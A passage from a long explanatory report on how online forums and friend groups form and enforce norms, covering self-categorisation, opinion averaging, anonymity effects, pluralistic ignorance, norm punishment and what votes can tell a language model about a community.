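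Spears describes an experiment in which people held discussions in groups of four, each with a British man, a British woman, a Dutch man and a Dutch woman. Views diverged between the British and Dutch members when they discussed whether British food is bad, and between the men and women when they discussed whether there should be more sport on television. The same four people could follow different norms because the first topic made nationality relevant and the second made gender relevant.

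The evidence is weaker for small groups whose members talk to each other without mentioning an out-group. Self-categorisation theorists argue that people in such groups still implicitly compare themselves with an out-group. They also suggest that strangers who meet for an experiment may not feel much like a group, which would explain the poor results.

Krizan and Baron (2006), in *Group polarization and choice-dilemmas*, tested the claim about implicit comparison. Participants discussed imaginary decisions between a safe option and a risky one, and only some were told where an out-group stood. Knowing the out-group's position did not change how much the groups polarised. Participants also said they thought little about out-groups unprompted, and those who thought about them more didn't polarise more.

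A lack of group feeling doesn't explain these results very well either. The participants showed signs of identifying with their groups, but how strongly they identified was unrelated to how closely they conformed to the group's view afterwards. The result may apply only to decisions like these, which have no obvious rival side, since few people identify as cautious in the way that they identify as film photographers.

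Postmes and colleagues' own identity groups are also an awkward case, because they polarised although the discussions involved no explicit out-group. Their members may have deduced the norm from what they believed students in general thought, without comparing students with anyone. This would still be deduction, but the meta-contrast ratio wouldn't describe it, because the ratio has no numerator without an out-group.

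An assistant on the film forum therefore shouldn't assume that every norm is a reaction to digital photographers. The ratio is most plausible for questions where members themselves keep making comparisons with digital photographers, such as editing. It probably explains little about whether to name the lab.

### Repeated averaging among friends

A model of the inductive route has to start with who listens to whom. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed one in 1974 for committees and teams that have to reach a common view. Each person has an opinion, hears the others' opinions and moves to a weighted average of them. Then everyone does it again:

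$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $x_j(t)$ is person $j$'s opinion after $t$ rounds and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives it. Each person's weights, including the weight they give to their own opinion, add up to 1.

Suppose the five friends are discussing how much of their holiday to spend together, from 1 (everyone does their own thing) to 9 (everyone does everything together). They also start at 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8. If each friend gives all five opinions equal weight, everyone is at 6.4 after one round.

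But they may not listen to each other equally. Maya is at 8, and each of the other four gives half the weight to their own opinion and half to hers. Maya gives all five opinions equal weight. After one round she drops to 6.4, and the others rise to 6.5, 7, 7 and 7.5. After two rounds she is at 6.88 and the others are between 6.45 and 6.95. They eventually converge on 6.77.

The result can also be calculated directly. With these weights, Maya's original opinion counts for 5/13 of the final answer and each of the others' for 2/13:

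$$\frac{5}{13}(8) + \frac{2}{13}(5 + 6 + 6 + 7) = \frac{88}{13} \approx 6.77$$

If everyone listened instead to the friend who started at 5, the same arithmetic would give 79/13, or about 6.08. The five starting opinions are the same in both cases, so the difference of 0.69 comes entirely from which friend the others listen to.

In larger groups, influence can pass through several people. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a person's influence on the final consensus depends on their *eigenvector centrality*, a measure that gives someone a high score if people with high scores listen to them. Someone with only one listener can therefore be very influential if that listener is influential and pays them close attention.

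According to the web page *DeGroot model*, opinions usually converge if everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others. But if three people in a circle each keep adopting the next person's opinion and ignoring their own, they'll pass the same three opinions around and never reach a consensus.

Golub and Jackson's *Naïve Learning in Social Networks* uses DeGroot's model to study when people who average this way can form accurate beliefs. They found that in some networks, people don't reach the belief that would be rational given everything the group knows. That is a serious fault if the friends are estimating how long a drive will take, but it's harder to say whether 6.77 is a mistake if they are deciding how they want to spend their holiday. Maya may have too much influence, or the others may care more about her happiness than about the exact number of shared lunches.

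These convergence results hold mathematically for any group that follows the rule, but they don't show whether friends follow it. Sherif's groups in the dark room did converge on an average, and they had no out-group to compare themselves with. Spears also describes research on student networks in which popular students had more influence on their friends' attitudes towards other groups. This fits the idea that people influence each other through personal ties, but it doesn't show that they average opinions, let alone with fixed weights.

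The weights probably aren't fixed. Because of past experience, the group may give Maya's opinion a lot of weight on campsites and none on restaurants. *Opinion Dynamics and the Evolution of Social Power in Influence Networks*, by Jia, MirTabatabaei and colleagues, combines DeGroot's averaging with a second process in which people's confidence in their own opinions, and their power over the group, change from one issue to the next.

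Postmes and colleagues' bond groups are also hard to explain by averaging. When their members could identify each other, they ended up at 4.93 on average, while the students' average before the discussions was 4.40. Equal averaging would have left each group's average unchanged. DeGroot's model could produce the shift if members with more extreme views also had more influence, but it can never take a group beyond the most extreme opinion already held in it. It therefore doesn't describe friends who talk each other into a plan that none of them would have considered alone. Postmes and colleagues think that members negotiate a position through their different arguments and experiences. Their experiments didn't test DeGroot's model, so using it to describe these groups is an inference.

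Even so, the example shows why a group's final position is a poor guide to how the group reached it. In the simplified version of Salzarulo's model, the forum's prototype is about 6.7 when its members have digital photographers in mind, and Maya's friends converge on about 6.8. An assistant that recorded only these numbers would see almost no difference between the two norms. But the forum's norm could change next week if its members started arguing with the purists, whereas the friends' next decision could be different if Maya stayed at home. To know how long its answer would stay true, an assistant would have to ask the forum's members whom they are comparing themselves with, and ask the friends whose opinion they were waiting for.

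## Do members say what they think?

Promising anonymity can help an assistant get honest answers when it asks members what they want, but it can also change what they think. A film photographer who likes retouched scans could say so without starting an argument, and one of the five friends could admit to hating tents without disappointing Maya. In the chat experiments by Postmes and colleagues, however, anonymity strengthened the norm in identity groups and weakened it in bond groups.

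### Groups that couldn't see each other

Postmes and Spears (2000), in *Refining the cognitive redefinition of the group*, report an experiment with the same topics, procedure and number of groups as the first of those two. The two papers almost certainly describe the same experiment, so their agreement doesn't count as a replication. But the earlier paper adds details about how seeing or not seeing photographs affected the students.

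The effect in identity groups was only a trend when tested on its own. The students always gave their opinions on a private questionnaire, so fear of the group's reaction can't easily explain the reversal between the two kinds of group. Hiding the photographs seems to have changed what they thought, not just what they were willing to say.

Students also rated how well they could form an impression of the others. In bond groups, seeing photographs raised the average rating from 4.77 to 5.70. In identity groups, it lowered the average from 5.91 to 4.89. Postmes and Spears hadn't expected this. Perhaps people in an identity group mainly want to know what the others think, and faces distract them.

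The better students thought they could read each other after the first discussion, the more strongly they held the usual student view after the second. Postmes and Spears therefore checked how much of the reversal these impressions could explain. The combination of anonymity and group type predicted impressions with a standardised coefficient of 0.42, and impressions predicted opinions with a coefficient of 0.45. Multiplying them gives the part of the effect that could work through impressions:

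$$0.42 \times 0.45 \approx 0.19$$

The total effect was 0.41, which leaves 0.22 for everything else. That remainder was no longer statistically significant, but with only 30 groups it could still be real. The researchers looked for this explanation after seeing the results. They didn't vary impressions directly, so whatever made a group easy to read may also have made it persuasive.

The students may also have guessed what the experimenters wanted. The instructions explained both kinds of group and told each student which kind they were in. Of the 90 students, 79 later named the kind they had been told, 7 weren't sure, and 4 named the other kind. Postmes and Spears replied that the photographs affected only whether students could identify each other, not whether the experimenters could identify them, so the pressure to please the experimenters was the same either way. They also doubted that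 students could have guessed that anonymity would have opposite effects in the two kinds of group.

That is a good answer to the charge of guessing, but the participants were still strangers. Members of the supposed bond groups rated their liking for each other at only 4.75 on average, just below the midpoint of the scale. The five friends have taken holidays together for years and may be able to read each other well without photographs, in which case hiding faces would make little difference.

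### Why would anonymity strengthen a norm?

Participants in three experiments on anonymity seem to have taken their cues from the role or group that their clothes suggested. Huang and Li (2016) describe the experiments in *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts*. In one, women in oversized hoods and coats gave longer electric shocks to the experimenters' accomplices than women in normal clothes with name tags. In another, identifiable soldiers gave longer shocks than anonymous ones. In the third, people dressed as nurses gave fewer shocks than people in Ku Klux Klan robes. The theory of deindividuation doesn't explain all three results. Many psychologists used to expect anonymity to weaken norms because, in this theory, people who feel lost in a crowd stop controlling themselves and behave badly.

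The *social identity model of deindividuation effects* (SIDE) explains this with two processes. In the cognitive one, if people already have a shared identity in mind, hiding their individual differences makes that identity stand out more, and they follow its norms more closely. If they are thinking of themselves as individuals, anonymity can strengthen that self-image instead. Spears describes a 1990 experiment in which anonymous people moved furthest towards their group's norm when the experimenters emphasised the group, but away from it when they emphasised individuals.

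The other process is strategic. People adjust what they say according to who can see it and punish them for it. A forum member who works for a maker of digital cameras may praise film only under a pseudonym. Anonymity lets that member express the forum's norm despite a powerful out-group, in this case the employer. It can also let someone who cares little about the forum ignore its norm, because the other members can't hold that person to account.

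A film photographer who posts anonymously may feel freer to disagree, or may feel more like a film photographer and agree more. SIDE predicts the second effect mainly for people who identify strongly with the group. Postmes and Spears concluded that SIDE's cognitive prediction applies only to groups with a common identity, which is why anonymity could reduce agreement in their bond groups.

### How well has the model held up?

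According to Spears, many studies have since found that groups influence their members more when people communicate anonymously by computer than when they meet face to face. In one, people who could see each other responded to how strong an argument was, while anonymous people paid more attention to the group's norms. Gender can be an exception, because hiding faces can make it less prominent. Hiding faces should still make nationality more prominent among British and Dutch people, who don't look very different. The experiment with mixed groups of British and Dutch men and women broadly confirmed both predictions.

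Huang and Li's meta-analysis of 13 journal articles found a small positive correlation of 0.16 between anonymity and conformity. The correlation was 0.22 in studies where participants knew of an out-group and 0.10 in studies where they didn't. It was 0.33 when researchers hid participants' appearance, but there was no good evidence of an effect when they put participants in separate rooms or withheld personal information. The meta-analysis included only peer-reviewed articles in English, so it may have missed unpublished studies that found no effect.

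These results make it risky to apply the model to an ordinary forum poll. The film forum's members usually can't see each other's faces, so an anonymous poll would hide only their usernames and posting histories. Hiding these is closer to withholding personal information, where the evidence is weakest.

The evidence for the reversal in bond groups is also limited. Postmes and colleagues found it again in their second experiment, but the same team ran both. Most of the other research supports only the part of the result about shared identity.

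### When members are wrong about each other

People can also hide what they think because of *pluralistic ignorance*, where most members privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that the others accept it.

The classic example is student drinking. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) summarises studies that Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published in 1993. Students from all four years of university rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than both their friends and the average student. Students can't, on average, be less comfortable than the average student, so they misjudged each other. They also overestimated how much other students agreed with each other.

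An earlier survey by Perkins and Berkowitz shows how large such a mistake can be. Almost two thirds of students said their own view was that getting drunk occasionally is fine if it doesn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20 percent chose either of two more permissive statements, but more than 60 percent thought one of those two represented the general attitude on campus.

Prentice and Miller also found that men's private attitudes moved over time towards the position they wrongly attributed to the average student. Women's attitudes didn't shift this way, but in a separate study both men and women who thought they differed from the average student showed signs of alienation from the university and their peers. An assistant that asked the men again later could therefore find more real support for a norm that started as a misunderstanding.

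The gap between students' own reported comfort with drinking and their estimates of others' comfort might exist partly because students wanted to look responsible to researchers. Schroeder and Prentice's experiment provides some evidence that the misunderstanding affects how much students drink. They randomly assigned first-year students at Princeton to one of two kinds of discussion, and 452 attended. Some saw and discussed the evidence that people overestimate each other's comfort with drinking, while others discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, the students who had learned about the misunderstanding reported drinking significantly less than the others. They may have felt less pressure to follow the drinking norm, rather than deciding that the norm was more moderate. But the drinking figures were also self-reported, so the students could again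 have been trying to make a good impression.

Correcting people's mistaken ideas about what others believe doesn't always change much. Geiger and colleagues (2025) told people how many others believe in climate change. This had little effect, except that people became slightly more willing to speak up.

### The forum's mistake and the friends' mistake

*A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) uses the term more broadly, for any case in which members systematically misjudge each other's attitudes, feelings or private behaviour. Miller describes one form that arises when people can't observe most of their group, and another when they can observe each other well. The distinction is based on how much members can see of each other, not on shared identity or personal ties, but the film forum fits the first form and the five friends fit the second.

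People on the forum have to judge the views of 60,000 members by the few who post. Those few may be unusual, because the people most willing to speak are often those whose views best fit the group's values. Miller cites research on a vegetarian student residence where members overestimated support for strict eating rules, partly because one very strict vegan was so visible. A few purists could similarly persuade the forum that nearly everyone objects to retouched scans.

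The purists may be sincere, and so may the members who agree with them in public. Miller points out that people who represent a group often express the values they associate with it, and may feel they are being true to that identity. Other members are mistaken when they take a sincere objection to retouched scans as evidence that the person doesn't enjoy them.

The five friends may still misread each other even though they can see every message, because people overestimate how clearly their private feelings show. One friend might write "camping works, I suppose" and think everyone can tell he dreads it. The others see another vote for camping. They may assume he means it even when they write much the same thing themselves out of politeness.

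A vote doesn't necessarily correct these mistakes. In research from around 1930 that Miller describes, most white members of American student fraternities said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but a majority consistently voted to exclude them. Those who were open to admitting minorities wrongly believed they were outnumbered.

An assistant could check for this mistake by asking each member what they want and what they think the others want. Suppose five forum members rate how much they'd like to see retouched scans as 4, 6, 7, 7 and 8 out of 9, and guess that the average member would say 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5, respectively. Their ratings average 6.4, but their guesses average 3.6. Members who like retouching more also guess higher, so people can judge others partly by themselves and still be wrong in the same direction.

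### Anonymous to whom?

Postmes and Spears varied only what members could see of each other during the discussion, not what the person asking the questions could see. Nobody in the group saw anyone else's final questionnaire. The experiment therefore didn't test an anonymous poll. If friends have already swayed each other in a chat under their own names, an anonymous poll afterwards may free them to disagree, but it can't restore the opinions they had before.

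Even within the group, anonymity depends on both whether members can see the others and whether the others can see them. Sassenberg, in *The two faces of anonymity*, points out that most earlier experiments changed both at once, because people who saw the others' photographs also knew that the others could see theirs. Sassenberg separated the two in a study where students at the University of Göttingen, which has a left-wing reputation, discussed politics in groups of three. Some saw photographs of the others, and some believed the others were seeing a photograph of them.

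Opinions moved further towards the group's norm when everyone seemed to be visible or nobody did than when only one side could see the other. Sassenberg had predicted that hiding either side would strengthen the norm, so this result was a surprise. A second experiment, in which people read made-up opinions instead of talking, found the same pattern in how much they agreed with the others' statements, but a weaker one in how much their own opinions changed.

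An anonymous poll under a thread of signed comments is lopsided in this way, because voters can see who wrote each comment but nobody can see how they voted. If the result applies to such polls, the forum's norm should influence those voters less than it would in a fully anonymous thread. This is a large extrapolation from photographs of students, and Sassenberg's experiments didn't compare identity groups with bond groups.

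The table applies these results to the film forum and the five friends. The second row comes closest to what Postmes and Spears tested, and the other rows are inferences.

| How the assistant asks | On the film forum | Among the five friends |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers under their own name | People may give the answer that suits a film photographer | People may give the answer that keeps the peace |
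| An anonymous discussion, then private answers | The forum's norm may have more influence on opinions | The group may have less influence on opinions |
| A discussion under names, then private answers | The norm may have less influence than in an anonymous discussion | People can disagree more freely, but may already have persuaded each other |
| Private answers before any discussion | People may still answer as film photographers | People may still guess what the others want and answer accordingly |

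The group influences members' answers in all of these settings, and that influence isn't always a distortion. The friends may want Maya to help them make up their minds. But anyone reporting their preferences should state whether the friends answered before or after talking to her, and who could see their answers.

### Does it help if an AI asks?

A member who doesn't mind other members knowing their opinion may still worry about what the interviewer will think. CXM's *Customers Confess to AI What They Would Never Tell Your Team*, a trade article, describes a 2014 experiment in which researchers told some people that a human was controlling a virtual interviewer and others that it ran by itself. People who believed they were talking only to a computer were less afraid of being judged and tried less to manage the impression they made.

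Recent AI interviewers can hold much more open conversations. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), which included questions on personal finances, crime and violence, most respondents said they were at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human one. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), people who knew they were talking to an AI rated it polite, clear and impartial. Neither result shows that people answered more truthfully, though comfort may encourage honesty.

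*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, suggests using them for sensitive topics on which people might give a human the socially acceptable answer. That makes sense for someone embarrassed about money, but less sense for a forum member who thinks the assistant works for the company that owns the site and could close the forum. According to SIDE's strategic process, that member would be cautious because they are identifiable to an outsider with power.

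Being interviewed by an AI can also change people's answers. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025) reports an experiment in which people gave AI chatbots more thoughtful answers about politics than in a traditional survey, but explaining their reasons also seemed to make their opinions slightly more polarised. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,800 people in which chatbots asked for more detail and sorted the answers into categories during the interview. The answers became more detailed, but people tended to accept categories that didn't fit. An assistant that asks "So you'd prefer the cottage?" may get a yes from someone who is only being agreeable.

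These studies interviewed people one at a time, mostly as members of the public. They didn't test whether friends are more honest with an AI about each other, or whether members of a forum stop speaking for the forum when an AI asks them privately. Among the five friends, the main worry is probably what the assistant will pass on. If it reports, without giving a name, that one person can't afford the cottage, the other four may still know who it is. A unanimous vote reveals everyone's answer. The assistant should therefore tell each friend, before asking, exactly what the others will see.

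## How does each kind of group enforce its norms?

Researchers expect identity groups to follow their norms more closely than bond groups do. In the course slides *Affective commitment*, Reagle repeats this claim from a 2012 textbook on online communities. The reasoning is that someone who cares about being a film photographer has a reason to act like one, whereas the five friends can tolerate a lot of odd behaviour from each other and stay friends.

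Most of the direct evidence comes from the second study in Sassenberg's *Common Bond and Common Identity Groups on the Internet*. Sassenberg logged 15 chat channels for 220 hours and looked at small habits, such as how people used smileys and greetings. If a channel has a norm for greetings and people follow it, their greetings should be much alike. The study measured how far they differed:

$$D = 1 - \sum_{k} p_k^2$$

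Here $p_k$ is the share of people's behaviour that takes form $k$. If seven of ten greetings are "hi", two are "hello" and one is "good evening", $D$ is 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), or 0.46. It would be 0 if everyone wrote "hi" and 0.8 if people used five greetings equally often.

The average was 0.48 in on-topic channels, which were mainly identity groups, and 0.54 in off-topic channels, which were mainly bond groups, so people in the identity groups behaved slightly more alike. The difference was significant in a one-tailed test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. The p-value in such a test is half that of an ordinary two-tailed test, so a result that only just passes at the 5 percent level would have a two-tailed p-value of 10 percent.

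Identification with the channel seemed to explain the difference. On-topic users identified more with their channels, and stronger identification went with more uniform habits. But the study covered 15 channels and was not an experiment, so writing alike could also lead people to feel more like a group.

Smileys and greetings aren't enough to support a general claim about conformity. People give up nothing by writing "hi" because everyone else does, while a film photographer who stops retouching loses something. The formula also counts every difference as a failure to conform, so the five friends would score as very mixed if they greeted each other with private nicknames, even though using the right nickname is the norm. The study measured how alike people were, not what happened to anyone who broke a norm.

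### Are groups harder on their own members?

If members of an identity group see each other as examples of "us", one member's bad behaviour reflects on all of them. For example, members of a film photography forum would be embarrassed if one of them were caught passing off digital pictures as film, but if a digital photographer did the same, it would only confirm their existing opinion of digital photographers.

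Psychologists call the resulting harshness towards insiders the *black sheep effect*. *Protecting the Ingroup* (Coull, Yzerbyt and colleagues, 2001) describes the original experiment, published by Marques, Yzerbyt and Leyens in 1988. Belgian participants judged either a Belgian or a North African who was likeable, neutral or unlikeable. They rated the unlikeable Belgian below the unlikeable North African, and the likeable Belgian above the likeable North African. A follow-up found the effect only for qualities that the participants' group considered defining.

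The usual explanation is that members protect the group's image by treating the offender as not really one of them. Coull and colleagues tested this on 63 psychology students, who read about four psychologists while a tape played facts about Andorra. Three were good at their jobs, but the fourth interrupted his patients and mixed up their records. Students who identified strongly with psychologists judged him more harshly than other students did. They also took in less of the tape while reading about him, which suggests they were thinking harder about him.

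An offender's standing in the group seems to matter too. *Membership role and subjective group dynamics* (Pinto, Marques and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the team's earlier experiments, the black sheep effect appeared for full members but not for new members or for marginal members, who had lost their commitment to the group. In the paper's first experiment, 51 Portuguese students were asked about two fictitious students with opposing views on a European university reform. One held the accepted view that students should unite to negotiate, and the other said students were too immature to take part in decisions. When both were full members of the participants' own university, participants rated the dissenter worst and moved closer to the accepted view. But when the only person defending that view was a marginal member, participants rated the dissenter much less harshly and moved towards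 the dissenter's opinion.

A respected regular who posts a retouched scan could strengthen the forum's norm or weaken it, depending on who objects. If another regular objects, members may support the rule more strongly. If the only complaint comes from someone who has already partly withdrawn from the forum, some members may start to wonder whether the regular who posted the scan has a point.

These findings are less useful because the evidence that people judge a badly behaved insider more harshly than an equally badly behaved outsider is not secure. Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues (2023), in *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment*, point out that many of the earlier studies were small, including one with 37 people spread over four conditions. They tested the effect in six experiments with 1,132 people in France and the United States. In one, Americans read about a brawl started by either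 American or foreign basketball fans and chose a fine for them. The pooled results showed almost no difference between judgments of insiders and outsiders (−0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.06).

These experiments tested only half of the black sheep effect, because they left out well-behaved insiders and outsiders. Members of some groups also had little in common. For example, a 21-year-old student may not feel that another 21-year-old's opinions reflect on "us". The effect might require strong identification with the group, but the two experiments that measured identification did not support that idea either.

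Another weakness is that the effect has usually been found in scenarios that people only imagine, as Rullo, Presaghi and Livi (2015) note in *Reactions to Ingroup and Outgroup Deviants*. In *For Members Only*, a bargaining study, punishing someone meant giving up money. One player proposed how to split $20, and the other could reject the offer, which left both with nothing. Players punished insiders more strictly than outsiders for slightly unfair offers. The black sheep effect may well be real, but it is too unreliable for an assistant to assume that the film forum will be harder on a member than on a visitor.

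### Rules and removals

A forum of 60,000 people can't rely on members' disapproval alone, because most members will never see a given post. It needs rules that strangers can read and moderators who can remove posts that break them.

Fiesler and colleagues studied these rules across about 100,000 Reddit forums in *Reddit Rules!* (2018). The rules had much in common but also depended heavily on context, as one would expect if a forum needs some rules because it is online and others because of its topic, such as film.

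Removed comments show the same mixture. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan and colleagues analysed 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large Reddit forums over ten months. They trained a program on each forum's removals and checked whether the other forums' programs would also flag them. Some norms, such as those against personal attacks and racist abuse, held in nearly all the forums. Others held in a smaller group of forums, and some in only one.

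Most of the film forum's removals could therefore be useless for learning what its members in particular want. Suppose moderators removed 1,000 comments last year, of which 950 were spam or abuse and 50 praised a retouching program. Other forums also remove spam and abuse, so only the 50 removals for praising the program are evidence about film photographers. An assistant that summarised all 1,000 would probably report that the community values civility.

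Written rules have gaps too. *One Style Does Not Regulate All* (Shahid, Agarwal and Vashistha, 2024) reviews earlier research on volunteer moderators, who usually add or change rules after someone misbehaves in a way they hadn't expected. So a rule against retouched scans is a sign that people have posted them, and if no rule forbids X-rays, probably nobody has tried to post one. Moderators also keep some rules hidden and often remove posts without giving a reason, because an explanation would help offenders get around the rule or start a dispute. On Reddit, many use bots that flag posts containing particular words, so a post can disappear for a word that nobody in the discussion minded.

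Neither Reddit study sorted forums into identity groups and bond groups. Applying their results to identity groups is an inference based on what most Reddit forums are for, and whether moderators want what members want is a separate question.

### Why friends might punish more

The five friends have no rules page or moderator, but each of them needs the others. In *Explaining Norm Enforcement*, Horne (2007) argues that how much a group punishes bad behaviour depends on this need as well as on the harm the behaviour does. "We punish because we care what people think of us," Horne told WSU News in *Confronting bad behavior*.

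In one of Horne's experiments, four people could each give up points for a fund that benefited everyone. Each contribution was worth either two or six points to every member. The players then decided how many of their own points to give each other. If they gave more to people who had contributed than to people who hadn't, they were enforcing a norm of contributing. A point received from someone else was worth the same as one's own in some groups and three times as much in others, so those players depended on each other.

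Suppose players in a dependent group give 10 points to a contributor and 4 to someone who kept everything. The 6-point difference leaves the second player the equivalent of 18 points worse off. Horne found that punishment was strongest when both contributions were worth a lot and the players depended on each other. Larger benefits from the fund didn't by themselves lead to stronger punishment.

In groups whose members wanted different things, people who depended on the others tended to enforce the norm that suited the others rather than the one they preferred, although they didn't always follow that norm themselves. One of the friends might tell another off for skipping the trip while privately wishing he could skip it too. An assistant would be wrong to infer from this that he wants to go.

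Another series of experiments examined why people punish when the punisher has to give something up and everyone else benefits without doing so. A computer-simulated thief stole from the players one at a time. Each victim decided whether to punish the thief, and the other players could then reward that decision with points. The more the players depended on each other, the more they rewarded victims who punished, and the more the victims punished. Players in highly dependent groups kept rewarding punishment even when the group lost more by it than it saved.

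This may not mean that close groups of friends are strict. Horne's players depended on each other for points but weren't necessarily fond of each other, and the thief was a piece of software, so punishing it couldn't spoil a friendship. It's much easier to imagine the five friends uniting against a landlord who kept their deposit than against Maya. Horne also reports that, in other research, a strong tie between the offender and the person who might punish them tends to make punishment weaker.

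The two kinds of group also differ in how much they lose when they expel a member as punishment. A forum that bans one of its 60,000 members still has 59,999. If the friends throw one person out, they lose a fifth of the group, and perhaps also anyone who was there mainly for that person.

In another experiment, Horne gave groups a kind of legal system that made it easier to have offenders punished. As people used it more, they gave each other less support for punishing and came to value their relationships less. If an assistant took over reminding friends who still owes money for the cottage, it might spare them some embarrassment but also take away one of the things they do for each other. Nobody seems to have tested this with an AI, and a laboratory experiment with points is very different from a holiday with friends.

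### What counts as a fair share

Members decide what to punish partly by what they think is fair, and people's idea of a fair division changes with how they see the recipients. *Third-Party Allocation of Rewards* (2014) asked people to divide rewards among others while getting nothing themselves. People divided the rewards more equally among members of one group than among two pairs or several separate individuals. Asking them to be just also led them to divide rewards more equally, including among the pairs and the separate individuals.

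Shared membership seems to be a reason for equal shares. If the film forum won a prize for a group exhibition, an even split among the exhibitors would be easy to defend, because each took part as a film photographer. If the five friends are seen as one group, they should split the cost of the cottage five ways. But they could also be seen as a web of separate relationships, and then it matters that one drove everybody there, another slept on the sofa, and a third can't really afford it.

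The people dividing the rewards were outsiders, as an assistant would be, so the study is better evidence of what an assistant's advice might resemble than of what friends think is fair. If five friends ask an assistant to "split this fairly" and it divides the cost by five, it could break a norm they have kept for years that the driver never pays for petrol.

### What happens in WhatsApp groups

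The best evidence here on how people who know each other enforce norms comes from India and Bangladesh. Shahid and colleagues interviewed 32 WhatsApp admins, who can delete messages and remove members. Of these, 23 ran private groups and nine ran public ones. The researchers also observed 30 public groups, which anyone with a link could join.

They sorted the admins' approaches into four styles from parenting psychology. The table shows the number of groups and describes the styles in plainer words.

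| How admins dealt with problem messages | Private groups with weaker ties, such as classmates or colleagues | Family and friends | Public groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set rules, explained them and removed messages | 15 | 7 | 0 |
| Stopped everyone but admins from writing | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Let things pass to avoid conflict | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Neglected the group | – | – | 21 |

Three private groups also suffered from neglect, but the study doesn't say which type they were.

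Groups whose members knew each other without being close most resembled a well-run forum. Their admins published rules, but when someone broke one, the admins often began with a private message or phone call asking the person to delete the post. They named the person in the group only if that failed. Several started deleting messages themselves once WhatsApp allowed it, and 12 of the admins had removed members who ignored repeated warnings.

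How admins enforced norms depended on the member's rank. They corrected junior colleagues in front of everyone but wrote to senior ones privately. In family groups, many people considered it disrespectful to correct an elder at all, so younger admins sent their relatives links from the World Health Organization and suggested they might like to read them. When one admin's uncle kept posting false health advice, the admin asked his father to talk to the uncle, who then stopped.

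In groups of friends and relatives, admins often did nothing. They told the researchers that forwarded messages weren't serious, or that a virus or a child playing with the phone must have sent the spam. In two groups of friends, everyone was an admin so that nobody would have power over the rest. Some admins left religious or political propaganda unanswered to avoid offending members. A few allowed hateful messages about religion or caste because they wanted to protect free speech and assumed people were venting. In other private groups, members who couldn't bear such messages left without complaining.

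This may be consistent with Horne's experiments, though it looks like the opposite of what they would suggest. Members who depend on others have a reason to do what those others approve of. In many of these families, the others approved of leaving one's elders alone, so members enforced that norm.

The public groups are a poor test of how identity groups behave. Most existed for job offers, sales or exam preparation. They averaged about 300 members, who barely interacted. An admin of a gambling group wouldn't remove spammers because they were his customers, and he was thinking of selling the group. Strangers who share an interest don't necessarily share an identity, and these members seem to have had little to defend. The private groups for animal rescue or other hobbies are probably closer to the film forum, but the study included only three of them.

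The interviews are also limited because the private groups' admins described their own conduct, and nobody checked their accounts against the messages. The researchers had also chosen people who had dealt with problem content. Deference to elders may be stronger in these families than among five university friends, so the friends might tell each other off more freely, though they would still have reason to do it in person rather than in the chat.

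### What an outsider can read afterwards

Enforcement on a forum leaves a record, though sometimes an incomplete one. Chandrasekharan and colleagues could study removed comments because they had collected comments as people posted them and later checked which were gone. Someone who arrives after a removal may see only a gap where the comment was. Enforcement among friends often leaves even less of a record.

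| What members or moderators do | What an outsider can find later | What the outsider would still have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Write a rule | The rule itself | Does anyone apply it? |
| Remove a post | A gap, and sometimes a reason | What did the post say, and who objected? |
| Criticise someone in public | The whole exchange | Did the silent members agree? |
| Have a private word | At most a deleted message or an apology | What was the offence? |
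| Leave someone out of the next plan | Usually nothing | Did it even happen? |

An assistant that learns norms from visible enforcement will therefore tend to learn more about forums than about circles of friends. It could also conclude that the friends have hardly any norms, because it never sees anyone punished for breaking one. The chat log of the family group with the uncle would show a run of health advice, no objections that worked, and then no more health advice, so a reader might think he had lost interest.

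Unchallenged messages are no better evidence of approval, and a language model that learns from posts that survive has the same problem. The assistant could ask the friends what annoys them, but it would need to ask each one privately. It might hear about Maya's lateness from four people who have never mentioned it to her.

Even an assistant that is in a group chat may not see the group enforce its norms. If one of five friends cancels at the last minute for the third year running, the other four can start a new chat without him and plan the trip there. The assistant would still be in the old chat, where it would see friendly messages but no plans for months.

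## What do votes and surviving posts tell a language model about a community?

Upvotes, replies and posts that nobody has removed are *acceptance signals*, because people can read them as approval. A forum produces thousands of them without a survey, and researchers already train language models on them. *LLUMI* (2026), a project on mental-health support, used Reddit votes to teach a model which replies people find supportive, then trained it further on human evaluations.

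Suppose the film forum's assistant also learns from votes. A comment that calls retouching cheating has a score of 40, and one that defends retouching has a score of 3. The assistant can infer that the forum dislikes retouching only if it has learned a real pattern in the forum's votes and that pattern reflects what members want. Three studies from 2026 mostly tested whether models learn such a pattern. All three research teams acknowledge that votes and other signs of acceptance are an imperfect guide to what members want.

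### Guessing which comment a forum prefers

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tests language models on four tasks, using 12,149 problems from 6,919 Reddit forums. A typical problem has a post and four of the comments under it, which differ in popularity and emotional tone. The model also gets a profile of the forum, which GPT-4o wrote from some of the forum's posts and comments.

| Task | What the model has to do | Best result |
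|---|---|---|
| Preference identification | Pick the comment the forum likes most | 40.3 percent correct (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Preference distribution | Estimate each comment's share of the forum's support | Rank correlation of 0.17 (Grok-4) |
| Community identification | Match the comments and their support to the right forum profile | 84.3 percent correct (GPT-4o) |
| Community-consistent generation | Write a reply in the forum's style | Highest rating for DeepSeek-R1 |

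The best model was right about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for guessing among four comments. Putting all the comments in order was harder. The rank correlation was only 0.17, where 1 means the order is right and 0 means it is no better than random.

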